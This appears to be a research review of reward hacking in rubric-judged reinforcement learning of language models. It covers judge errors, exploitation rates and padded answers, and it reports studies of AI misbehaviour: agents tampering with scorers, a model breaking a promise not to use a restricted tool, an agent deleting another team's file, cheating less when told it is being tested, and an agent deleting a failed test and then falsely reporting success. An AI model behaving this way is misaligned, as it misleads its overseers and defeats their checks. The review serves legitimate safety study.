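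The historical source for this rise and fall is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao and colleagues, 2022). A "gold" reward model took the place of human judgement, and its preferences served as training data for proxy reward models. The experiments then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked its gold score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one, which measures how far the policy has moved. The gold scores fitted two simple curves:

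$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Best-of-$n$ means sampling $n$ answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much the early optimisation helps and $\beta$ measures how quickly the proxy starts to mislead. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

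Larger policies started better and gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores grew by about as much as it did for smaller policies. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting policy led to a higher proxy score at a given distance but didn't measurably improve the gold score. GRPO includes such a penalty, so developers shouldn't count on the penalty to prevent gaming.

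*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of preference data used to fit the proxy. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and its law fits the results closely ($R^2$ of 97% to 99%). In both studies the proxy is a reward model fitted to comparisons and the gold standard is another model. A rubric judge isn't fitted this way, so the pattern may carry over to checklists without following the same curves.

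### Four ways to gain points

Suppose an early policy writes a plain report on the home-battery market in 2030. The report gives a range and contains no unsupported figures, but it has no table, cites only three sources and doesn't explain what drives the range. It scores 5/12 on the five-criterion rubric from the earlier example. Each of the following changes would raise that score.

| Change to the report | Points gained | Is the new mark correct? | Is the reader better off? | Cause |
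|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how subsidies and cell prices move the range | 3 | yes | yes | Real improvement |
| Says that "various market factors" drive the range | 3 | no | no | Judge error |
| Puts four forecasts in a table, without noting that they define the market differently | 2 | yes | no, and perhaps misled | Rubric gap |
| Moves the low, middle and high cases into the developer's usual table | 2 | yes | about the same | House style |

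GRPO can't distinguish the explanation from "various market factors", which takes three words and no research, because both earn 3 points. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression, in which an evaluator gives many different behaviours the same score and training pushes the policy towards whichever is easiest to produce.

The table of four forecasts is a harder case than the vague phrase because the graders made no mistake. One forecast might include installation and another only the battery packs. A reader might notice this difference if the forecasts were in separate paragraphs, but readers of a table are likely to compare the figures directly, even though they cover different things.

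House style is a problem for the formal definition. If moving three numbers into the standard table adds 2 points and leaves quality unchanged, the inequality is satisfied and the move counts as gaming. Whether it should count depends on what the developer wants, which can't be determined from the report's text. A company whose analysts read fifty of these reports a week may want the figures in the same place every time. The layout is then part of true quality, and the report has improved slightly. If nobody cares about the layout, the change doesn't harm the reader, but the developer may still mistake a rising score for better research.

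### Hard cases

A rough test for a single item is whether the writer would still include it, and whether it would still inform the reader, if it earned no credit.

A report might discuss four forecasts over three paragraphs, then list them in a table with columns for the publisher, the year and the market definition. The table lets readers compare the definitions in a few seconds, so a writer with no rubric might well include it. A strict judge of originality would still call it padding, because it contains no new facts. A criterion that rewards this table would also reward a table with a single row, which doesn't help readers.

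**An agent may cite a real, relevant source that it never read.** It writes a sentence from memory, finds a suitable title in its search results and attaches the link, and the source happens to support the sentence. A reader who follows the link will find what they need, so the citation passes the half of the test about informing the reader. But it still misleads, because it suggests that the claim came from the source or that someone checked it there. Over many reports, an agent that cites without reading will sometimes link to a page that contradicts its claim. The agent's log of searches and opened pages is better evidence of this habit than the finished report, though opening a page doesn't guarantee that the agent used it.

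A report that puts a market at between $8 billion and $40 billion may be honest about ignorance. If published forecasts really disagree that much, the range is the most useful estimate it can give, and narrowing it would be false precision. But the policy that wrote the report might also have learned that a wide range is rarely wrong. To tell which, we have to compare reports on different markets and see whether those with good data get narrow ranges and new ones get wide ranges. One report can't show that, although it can at least explain what would have to happen for the market to reach $40 billion.

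**A report can fill a required limitations section with generic caveats.** "Forecasts are uncertain and market conditions may change" is true, and the rubric asked for limitations, so the judge is right to give credit. But the sentence would fit a report on any market. Without the credit, the writer would probably leave it out, and no reader would miss it. This is the clearest example of gaming among the four, though the rubric's author deserves some of the blame for requiring only that the section exist.

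Taken alone, the counterfactual half of the test would count every success of training as gaming. The early policy didn't explain what drives the range, and if training taught it to, the explanation is there because it earned credit. So an item's dependence on credit is only a reason to look more closely at whether it informs anyone. Establishing that dependence is also expensive, because deleting the criterion when the model is in use doesn't remove a habit that training has already formed. A developer would have to train another policy without the criterion and compare the two.

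Usefulness to the reader isn't a complete standard either. A company may need a legal disclaimer that informs nobody, and a table that helps an analyst may slow down someone who wants a single number.

The test also cannot detect omissions. A policy can avoid the penalty for unsupported figures by giving fewer figures, and every remaining sentence in its reports might pass. A developer would have to notice what was missing, perhaps by comparing the reports with earlier ones, so absence criteria need a different check from presence criteria.

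### Gaming and reward-seeking

A policy can game a checklist without knowing that a judge exists. For example, a generic caveat can spread through its reports because high-scoring answers happened to contain it. Reward-seeking is a disposition, and a model may have it without gaming anything. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines it as a model representing its grader and acting on what it believes the grader rewards.

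Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can reward hack without being a reward-seeker, and the reverse. A coding model that skips every difficult test out of habit is reward hacking without reasoning about a grader, while a reward-seeker may do good work if its grader rewards good work. In one of their examples, a model did both. A user asked it for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

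Such examples are striking, but they are a poor basis for measurement, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. The researchers therefore changed the beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

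$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $f$ is the feature, $G$ the grader and $D$ the opposing party. The opposing party is necessary because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users share it, and then follow the grader in order to please them. As a check on the method, the researchers also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the right party for all three.

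They then applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a test of honesty in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after learning from documents that said the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When the two preferences were swapped, it broke its promise 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's rate was already close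 to 87% before it learned from any documents, so most of the difference between 87% and 9% came from the belief that the grader wanted honesty.

Training a model to cheat can also strengthen its disposition to do so. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had a mean grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less for a similar version of Kimi K2.5.

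This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but it comes from coding tasks and honesty scenarios, not research reports, and from checkpoints that no user received. If a report writer were a reward-seeker, fixing its rubric would be less reassuring than it seems, because a new criterion against generic caveats would improve its reports only while it believed that someone was checking for such caveats.

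### How often frontier models cheat

On 6 December 2026, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is a finding of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company had launched a few days earlier. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, and these are some of the rates from the two sources:

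| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The estimates are very uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top could easily change, but the difference between 1% and 60% won't disappear.

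Neither Gray Swan nor Faisal describes a scenario in which the product is a written report, and other recent evaluations don't test report writing either. The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents chains of tool-using tasks, found reward hacking rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 somewhat older models. One of the shortcuts it tests for is skipping a verification step, which loosely resembles citing a page without reading it.

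These evaluations mostly check for what Wang, Tian and colleagues call environment-level and evaluator-level exploitation, such as rewriting a test or manipulating the scorer. Adding an unnecessary table or a generic caveat is feature-level exploitation in their terms, because the model produces more of a superficial trait that correlates with high scores. A model could never tamper with the scorer in any Gray Swan scenario and still fill its reports with empty caveats.

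Low rates may also depend partly on whether the model can tell that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when a single sentence said that the environment was part of a benchmark. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). The comparison covers only one environment and comes from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the results very tentative. It doesn't establish that Gray Swan's figures are too low, but it is a reason not to assume that they hold outside tests.

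*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) provides the closest available measurement of dishonest report writing. It examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then wrote a summary with a tick beside "Integration Tests Converted". A judge who read only that summary would probably have given the agent full marks on a criterion for converting the tests.

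## When the judge credits what is not there

If a policy's summary falsely marks a checklist item as met, the policy earns credit only if the judge accepts it. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a policy gains points this way during training, on medical and science questions that it answers without searching. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and two on about 19,800 science questions, each question with its own rubric. In each subject, one copy was trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. All other settings were the same.

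A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then regraded the answers using the same rubrics and instructions. Because only the judge differs, this comparison can reveal judge errors but not gaps in the rubrics.

### The exploitation rate

A score can rise because the answers improve or because the judge makes more mistakes in their favour. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the policy had just started to pass. Every 25 training steps they saved a checkpoint, a copy of the policy at that point, and had it answer the same 300 test questions per subject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at one checkpoint and had marked it as not met at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the share of the newly credited weight that all three panel members reject:

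$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in K_t} w_c\, u_c}{\sum_{c \in K_t} w_c}$$

Here $K_t$ is the set of criteria newly credited at checkpoint $t$, $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$, and $u_c$ is 1 if every panel member marks criterion $c$ as not met and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example, two successive checkpoints each write a report on the home-battery market:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, earlier | Training judge, now | Panel members who accept it now |
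|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a range for 2030 | 2 | met | met | 3 |
| Explains what drives the range | 3 | not met | met | 0 |
| Compares the forecasts in a table | 2 | not met | met | 3 |
| States how each forecast defines the market | 3 | not met | met | 1 |

The new credits have a total weight of 3 + 2 + 3 = 8. All three panel members reject credits with a weight of 3, so the rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The range doesn't count because it was already credited. The market definitions don't count as an error because one panel member accepts them. If two rejections out of three were enough, the rate would be 6/8, or 75%. The real calculation pools the criteria of all 300 questions.

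### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues chose the two judges by comparing candidates with the panel's majority vote, on answers that the policy had written before training.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Marks that wrongly give credit, medical | 10.3% | 4.8% |
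| Marks that wrongly give credit, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| Exploitation rate during training, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of training, about two-thirds of the weight newly credited by the weak judge on medical questions went to criteria that the whole panel rejected. The rate was much lower with the strong judge and did not trend upward.

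The exploitation rates are far above the error rates before training because the denominators differ. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria, but most criteria keep the same mark from one checkpoint to the next. A mistake that comes and goes counts as a new credit each time it returns, so even a policy that had learned nothing would have a nonzero exploitation rate.

For the same reason, the rate can rise even if the policy hasn't learned to cause more mistakes, so a rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the new credits early in training have a total weight of 100, with 60 from real improvements and 40 from mistakes. If the policy later starts to run out of improvements and earns only 20 for them, while the mistakes stay at 40, the rate climbs from 40% to 67%.

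The scores themselves make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. If mistakes merely came and went, the training judge's score would level off when the panel's did. Instead, the weak judge's score kept rising until the end of training or close to it. The panel's score on medical questions rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was back at 0.36 by step 450. In science it went from 0.30 to 0.36 and then to 0.35. So training with the weak judge did improve the answers by the panel's marks, mostly in the first half of the run, and after that only the training judge's score went up. (The self-internalization gap, a signal that the paper computes from the policy's own probabilities, peaks at roughly the same time as the panel's score.)

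Larger policies had the same problem. With the weak judge on medical questions, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions earned higher marks from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

HealthBench provides a check that uses physician-written criteria and a different grader, GPT-4.1. When the policy was trained with the weak judge, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost a quarter of its gain, but the scores they list give about a fifth. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. The loss with the weak judge is modest, and a developer who compared only the first and last checkpoints would have called the run a success.

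Fan and Yoon (2026) found a similar divergence in *MetaRubric*. They trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. In both runs, the training reward rose while scores from a separate panel of three models fell. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to come in for check-ups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit.

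They also tested the judges without relying on a panel's opinion of the answers. For 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training, GPT-5.5 deleted everything that met a particular criterion and left the general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of those criteria, and GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%. In a control, GPT-5.5 deleted general remarks and left the required content, and GPT-4o-mini kept 93.1% of the credits and GPT-5.4-mini 95.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content lowered the rate by only 11 points more than removing general remarks did. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content in some answers, but that would explain the 82% only if most of its edits had failed.

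### Three kinds of error

Mahmoud and colleagues also classified the 53,447 wrong credits from their four main runs. GPT-5.4 described the structure of each error in one sentence, leaving out the subject matter, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into categories. In 36.0% of cases, the judge credited a multi-part criterion when the answer met only some of the parts. In 34.6%, it treated unstated content as stated. In the other 29.4%, it matched the answer to the criterion too loosely.

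Each kind has two varieties. The criteria and reports in this table are invented:

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the criterion missing | 32.9% | Gives a 2030 forecast and says whether it includes installation | The forecast alone |
| Too few items | 3.1% | Explains at least three risks to the forecast | One risk explained, two more named |
| Content inferred | 17.9% | States that the forecast assumes subsidies will continue | "Subsidies have supported demand since 2022" |
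| Supporting reason missing | 16.6% | Recommends one forecast, with the reason for preferring it | The recommendation alone |
| Related concept accepted | 8.3% | Gives the market's size in revenue | Its size in gigawatt-hours |
| Only the topic matches | 21.1% | States that cell prices explain most of the gap between the low and high cases | "Battery prices remain an important factor" |

In every row, the report has something close to what the criterion requires but easier to write.

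The largest category is surprising because the judge's instructions already require every part of a criterion to be met, but evidently that isn't enough to make the judge strict.

The categories overlap. If a criterion asks for a recommendation and a reason, a report that gives only the recommendation could go in the first row or the fourth. The nearly even split between the three kinds may partly depend on how the sorting model classified such cases.

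### Why a stronger judge makes the same kinds of error

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the different types of error were nearly the same for both models. These proportions also barely changed between subjects or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limits of marking with rubrics rather than the weaknesses of one model.

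*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) offers some independent support for this. It compares ordinary LLM judges with two models of a different type, which return a probability for each permitted mark and write no explanation, on 5,003 criterion-level marks that have human labels. Where one of these models, Jev, was most confidently wrong, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong mark 96.0% of the time. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. More expensive models from the same vendors repeated the errors. On criteria with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with people, although noise in the human labels or unstated rating conventions could produce that pattern.

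The two judges may have a similar mix of errors simply because they marked the same rubrics. If many criteria have two parts, any judge has many chances to overlook the second part. A better judge does this less often, but these oversights can still make up the same share of its errors. The mix of errors would then reflect the rubrics as much as the judges.

The classification could also make the judges look more alike than they are. GPT-5.4 saw the criterion and the judges' explanations but not the answer, and it was told to say why the training judge "was fooled". It could not conclude that the panel, which included GPT-5.4, had made the mistake. With one model classifying every case under those instructions, the proportions might well be similar for any judge. Splitting the compound criteria and repeating the training would distinguish between these possibilities better than more classification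 by models.

### How well the panel agrees with experts

The whole measurement depends on the panel, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared its marks with those of medical and science experts on 200 questions, with about 3,200 marks in each subject. They report macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, which averages a grader's accuracy on "met" and "not met" so that the more common mark doesn't dominate.

| Grader | Medical | Science |
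|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| All three panel members reject | 80.5 | 80.3 |

These scores are in the range of agreement between human experts on similar tasks. They justify calling GPT-4o-mini the weaker judge, although the difference is only four to six points. But GPT-OSS-120B agrees with the experts as well as the panel members do, so when the panel rejects a credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave, there is little reason in the human data to assume that the panel is right. Some of the 15–28% exploitation under the strong judge may therefore reflect the panel's strictness.

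The experts also marked answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, under different rubrics. Those answers weren't optimized against a judge, so the comparison doesn't establish how well the panel grades answers from a model trained against one for 450 steps.

Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because they count a credit as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. The rates are lower bounds relative to a majority vote of the same panel. They would be lower bounds relative to human judgement only if the three members were never wrong together, and models often are. In *RubricEval*, a test of judges on instruction-following criteria, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that when four judges agreed unanimously, they matched human labels 96.6% of the time, which is reassuring. But in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of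 the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole set.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much a panel's agreement is worth. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. For three frontier models from different companies, choosing the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.56, so the panel was worth about 1.4 independent judges. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the errors that remained were largely the same ones.

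Shared errors could bias the exploitation rate either way. If the panel members are too lenient in the same places as GPT-4o-mini, they miss wrong credits and the rate is too low. If they share a tendency to require explicit wording where an expert would accept an implication, the rate is too high. OpenAI made the two training judges and one of the panel members, so some shared leniency is plausible.

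Each setting also had only one training run. The paper's error bars cover the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs, so a difference of a few points between runs means little. The broad pattern is better supported, because the exploitation rate rose under the weak judge in both subjects and at all three policy sizes. Fan and Yoon found a similar divergence with a different policy and panel, though they also trained each setting only once.

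### When a cheap judge is good enough

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found that the judge that agrees most closely with frontier models isn't reliably the best one for training. They trained Qwen3 models with up to a dozen judges on medical, legal and financial questions, and had three frontier models mark the results. On HealthBench, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.37 with GPT-OSS-20B as its judge and 0.46 with Grok 4.20, even though GPT-OSS-20B agreed more closely with the frontier models. Gemma 4 26B led to a score of 0.45 and cost about 45 cents per thousand tasks, while marking the same tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 would have cost $133.

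Very weak judges still did harm. Two judges had the same agreement score, about 0.76 on the harder HealthBench questions, but training with Gemma 4 26B gave one of the best results, while training with Qwen3-8B left the policy worse than it was before training. Qwen3-8B doesn't always fail as a judge, since DR Tulu had made most of its gains with it. An agreement score counts a judge's errors on a fixed set of answers, but it doesn't measure how easily a policy can learn to cause those errors.

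Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, conclude from a review of 58 studies, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, that random errors mostly slow learning down, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger can stall or wreck training, sometimes even when they are rare at first. In GRPO, random mistakes favor different answers each time, so their effects tend to cancel out. But if a judge reliably gives credit for a remark that guidelines vary by region, every answer containing that remark gains an advantage, and the remark spreads. Plesner and colleagues didn't test for this kind of exploitation, so their cheap judges may have had few exploitable errors, or the policies may not have found them within about 100 steps.

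How a developer uses the judge also matters. GPT-OSS-120B restrained gaming as the strong judge in the Scale AI experiments. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) instead had it read the whole rubric and give each answer one overall mark. Training with this judge produced the most bloated answers in the study, with 97% reaching a limit of roughly 1,000 tokens, compared with 4% before training. The policy's HealthBench score under that limit fell from 0.266 to 0.208, whereas training with GPT-4o-mini raised it to 0.296. Cutting the long answers short probably accounts for part of the fall, and GPT-4o-mini was also the grader in the final test.

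Marking criteria separately may help. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was right 82.2% of the time when it marked one criterion per call and explained its reasoning first, and 70.4% of the time when it marked the whole list at once. But when Mahmoud and colleagues tried separate marking on the medical questions with expert labels, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

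## When the checklist is met and the answer gets worse

A better judge gives less undeserved credit, but it still applies the same rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested the model they had trained on medical questions with their strong judge. The same three frontier models as before compared its answers to 500 questions with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

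On 432 questions, the same pair of answers had a majority winner both when judged with the rubric and when judged without it. On 304 of those questions, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
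| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The loss is much smaller on HealthBench, where the untrained model won about 57% of the decided comparisons. Replacing the weak training judge with a strong one reduced the fall in the overall rating from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the model trained with the strong judge still won only 37.6% of comparisons in science.

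### Why a perfect judge might not be enough

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation that would hold even if the judge never made a mistake:

1. A rubric's author can list what a good answer should contain.
2. Nobody can list all the ways in which an answer might be wrong, bloated or misleading.
3. Rubrics therefore reward inclusion more than they punish error.
4. Training therefore adds content, including content that makes the answer worse.

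Suppose a report on the home-battery market meets every criterion and then adds four paragraphs on recycling that include a wrong growth rate. If no criterion covers recycling or errors in general, a perfect judge gives it the same score as the report without those paragraphs. If a policy can't see the criteria it will be graded on, it has an incentive to add such paragraphs, because they might meet one and can't lower the score.

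### Listing what an answer should contain

This part of the argument is mostly right. The rubrics in the medical experiment have about 26 criteria per question, and half the weight goes to specific facts, such as plasma volume rising more than red cell mass during pregnancy.

Grading by checklist is harder when experts disagree. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a clinical question whose three checklist items all restate one side of a disputed treatment decision. An answer that uses the diagnostic criteria to argue for the other side scores zero.

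A checklist of what an answer should contain also does little to measure what the answer emphasizes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes only "My baby has a fever." A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with medical rubrics replied with 10,890 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. One criterion was that a referral to emergency care should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking help.

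### Listing what can go wrong

A rubric can't list every possible error, but it doesn't need to. The criterion "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers all factual errors, and a perfect judge could apply it. Another general criterion could forbid unnecessary material. So the argument shows that the rubrics in use would fail even under a perfect judge, but not that every rubric must. Real judges struggle with general criteria because they have to check every claim in the answer.

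Rubric authors can also predict the likely mistakes on a particular task. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, builds its rubrics around such predictions, and 28% of its 1,131 mandatory criteria test whether the answer avoids a specific trap. This is far from the usual practice, but KWBench is a benchmark, whereas a policy in training keeps changing after the rubric's author has made these predictions. *Recursive Reward Improvement* examined cases in which an answer that exploited a rubric seemed to have beaten a more honest one. In a third of them, the largest category, the exploiting answer met its criteria but also contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion covered, because the negative criteria named only the errors their author had anticipated.

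Punishing errors would not stop padding. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward based on how many of an answer's claims have support, and found that it rose with the number of true claims that were irrelevant to the question.

### What the reward pays for

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria carry 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. HealthBench's rubrics are less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

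| What the criterion requires | Type | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact | presence | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items, such as three symptoms | presence | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mention of a topic | presence | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A safety disclaimer | presence | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A style or format | presence | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
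| No incorrect statements | absence | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoiding a particular fault | absence | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gains were in disclaimers and mentions of a topic, which take little knowledge to add. Gains in specific facts were much smaller.

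The weights favor meeting presence criteria even if the policy then fails absence criteria. The gain on presence criteria raised the average score by about 13.4 percentage points. Failing every absence criterion would have lowered it by only about 4.4 points compared with the untrained model.

Oddly, the table shows that after training, the judges found slightly more answers free of incorrect statements when they used the rubric, even though they rated factual correctness lower without it. Perhaps they check facts less carefully when accuracy is one of 26 items.

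The imbalance is partly a choice. Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric-writing model to give an essential criterion a weight of 5 and a pitfall only −1 or −2. (Their weighted-sum runs used fixed weights instead, with 0.9 for pitfalls.) The instructions also allow a pitfall to begin with "Does not mention". Such a pitfall penalises an omission, so it still rewards the policy for adding something, despite its negative weight.

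*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the incentive directly by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them with an ordinary medical rubric reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, and adding correct but unrequested material raised it by 22.7. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test changed the score by +0.3, and deleting the key recommendation changed it by −0.9. Both changes were within the roughly one-point shift that paraphrasing alone produced. In science, where criteria often require a derivation, naming an item did not raise the score, but unrequested material still added 10.8 points. The training judge's mistakes may account for some of the 7.3 points, but a perfect judge could well have rewarded the correct, unrequested material too.

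### What training adds

In the strong-judge medical run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The number of factual claims rose, and so did the number of incorrect ones.

To relate these changes to the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question across eight checkpoints. Pooling the questions would have been misleading because hard questions have both lower scores and more errors. Answers that met more presence criteria than usual for their question tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting more presence criteria had about zero correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect. This suggests that errors increased mainly because answers made more claims, not because each claim was more likely to be wrong. Meeting absence criteria had no correlation with length.

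*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with the same starting model and medical dataset but a different training judge. Answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. The share of presence criteria met rose from 20.3% to 35.3%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 40.4% to 37.2%.

In one of their examples of the extra text, the trained policy is asked whether allergies cause coughing. It answers, wishes the user well and signs off as "Qwen". It then adds a note on emergencies, signs off again, and starts over under the heading "Detailed Information", repeating much of the same advice about antihistamines. In another example, a policy trained on science questions solves a calculus problem correctly, finding that a force does 2π units of work around a circle. It then adds a verification step that wrongly calls the force conservative, which would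 make the work zero, but keeps its original answer.

### Whether the judges without a rubric are right

The judges without a rubric still had instructions that amount to a short general one. They were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Padding lowers an answer's scores for both conciseness and relevance. For factual correctness, an answer with one or two errors gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3. The fall of 0.85 therefore corresponds to roughly one more error per answer, and a longer answer can lose that much even if each claim is just as reliable.

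Changing these instructions can greatly change the results. One of the alternative policies that Ryu and colleagues trained beat the untrained model in 20.7% of comparisons under the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, but in 88.6% under a different set. The second test didn't include the ordinary rubric-trained policy, so we don't know how much its poor result depends on the wording of the instructions.

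Judges also disagree. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare answers from before and after ordinary rubric training, without showing them the rubric. On medical questions, both preferred the untrained model, one in 65.7% of decided comparisons and the other in 93.6%. On science questions, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of them, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in only 1.2%. On writing tasks, both almost always preferred the trained model.

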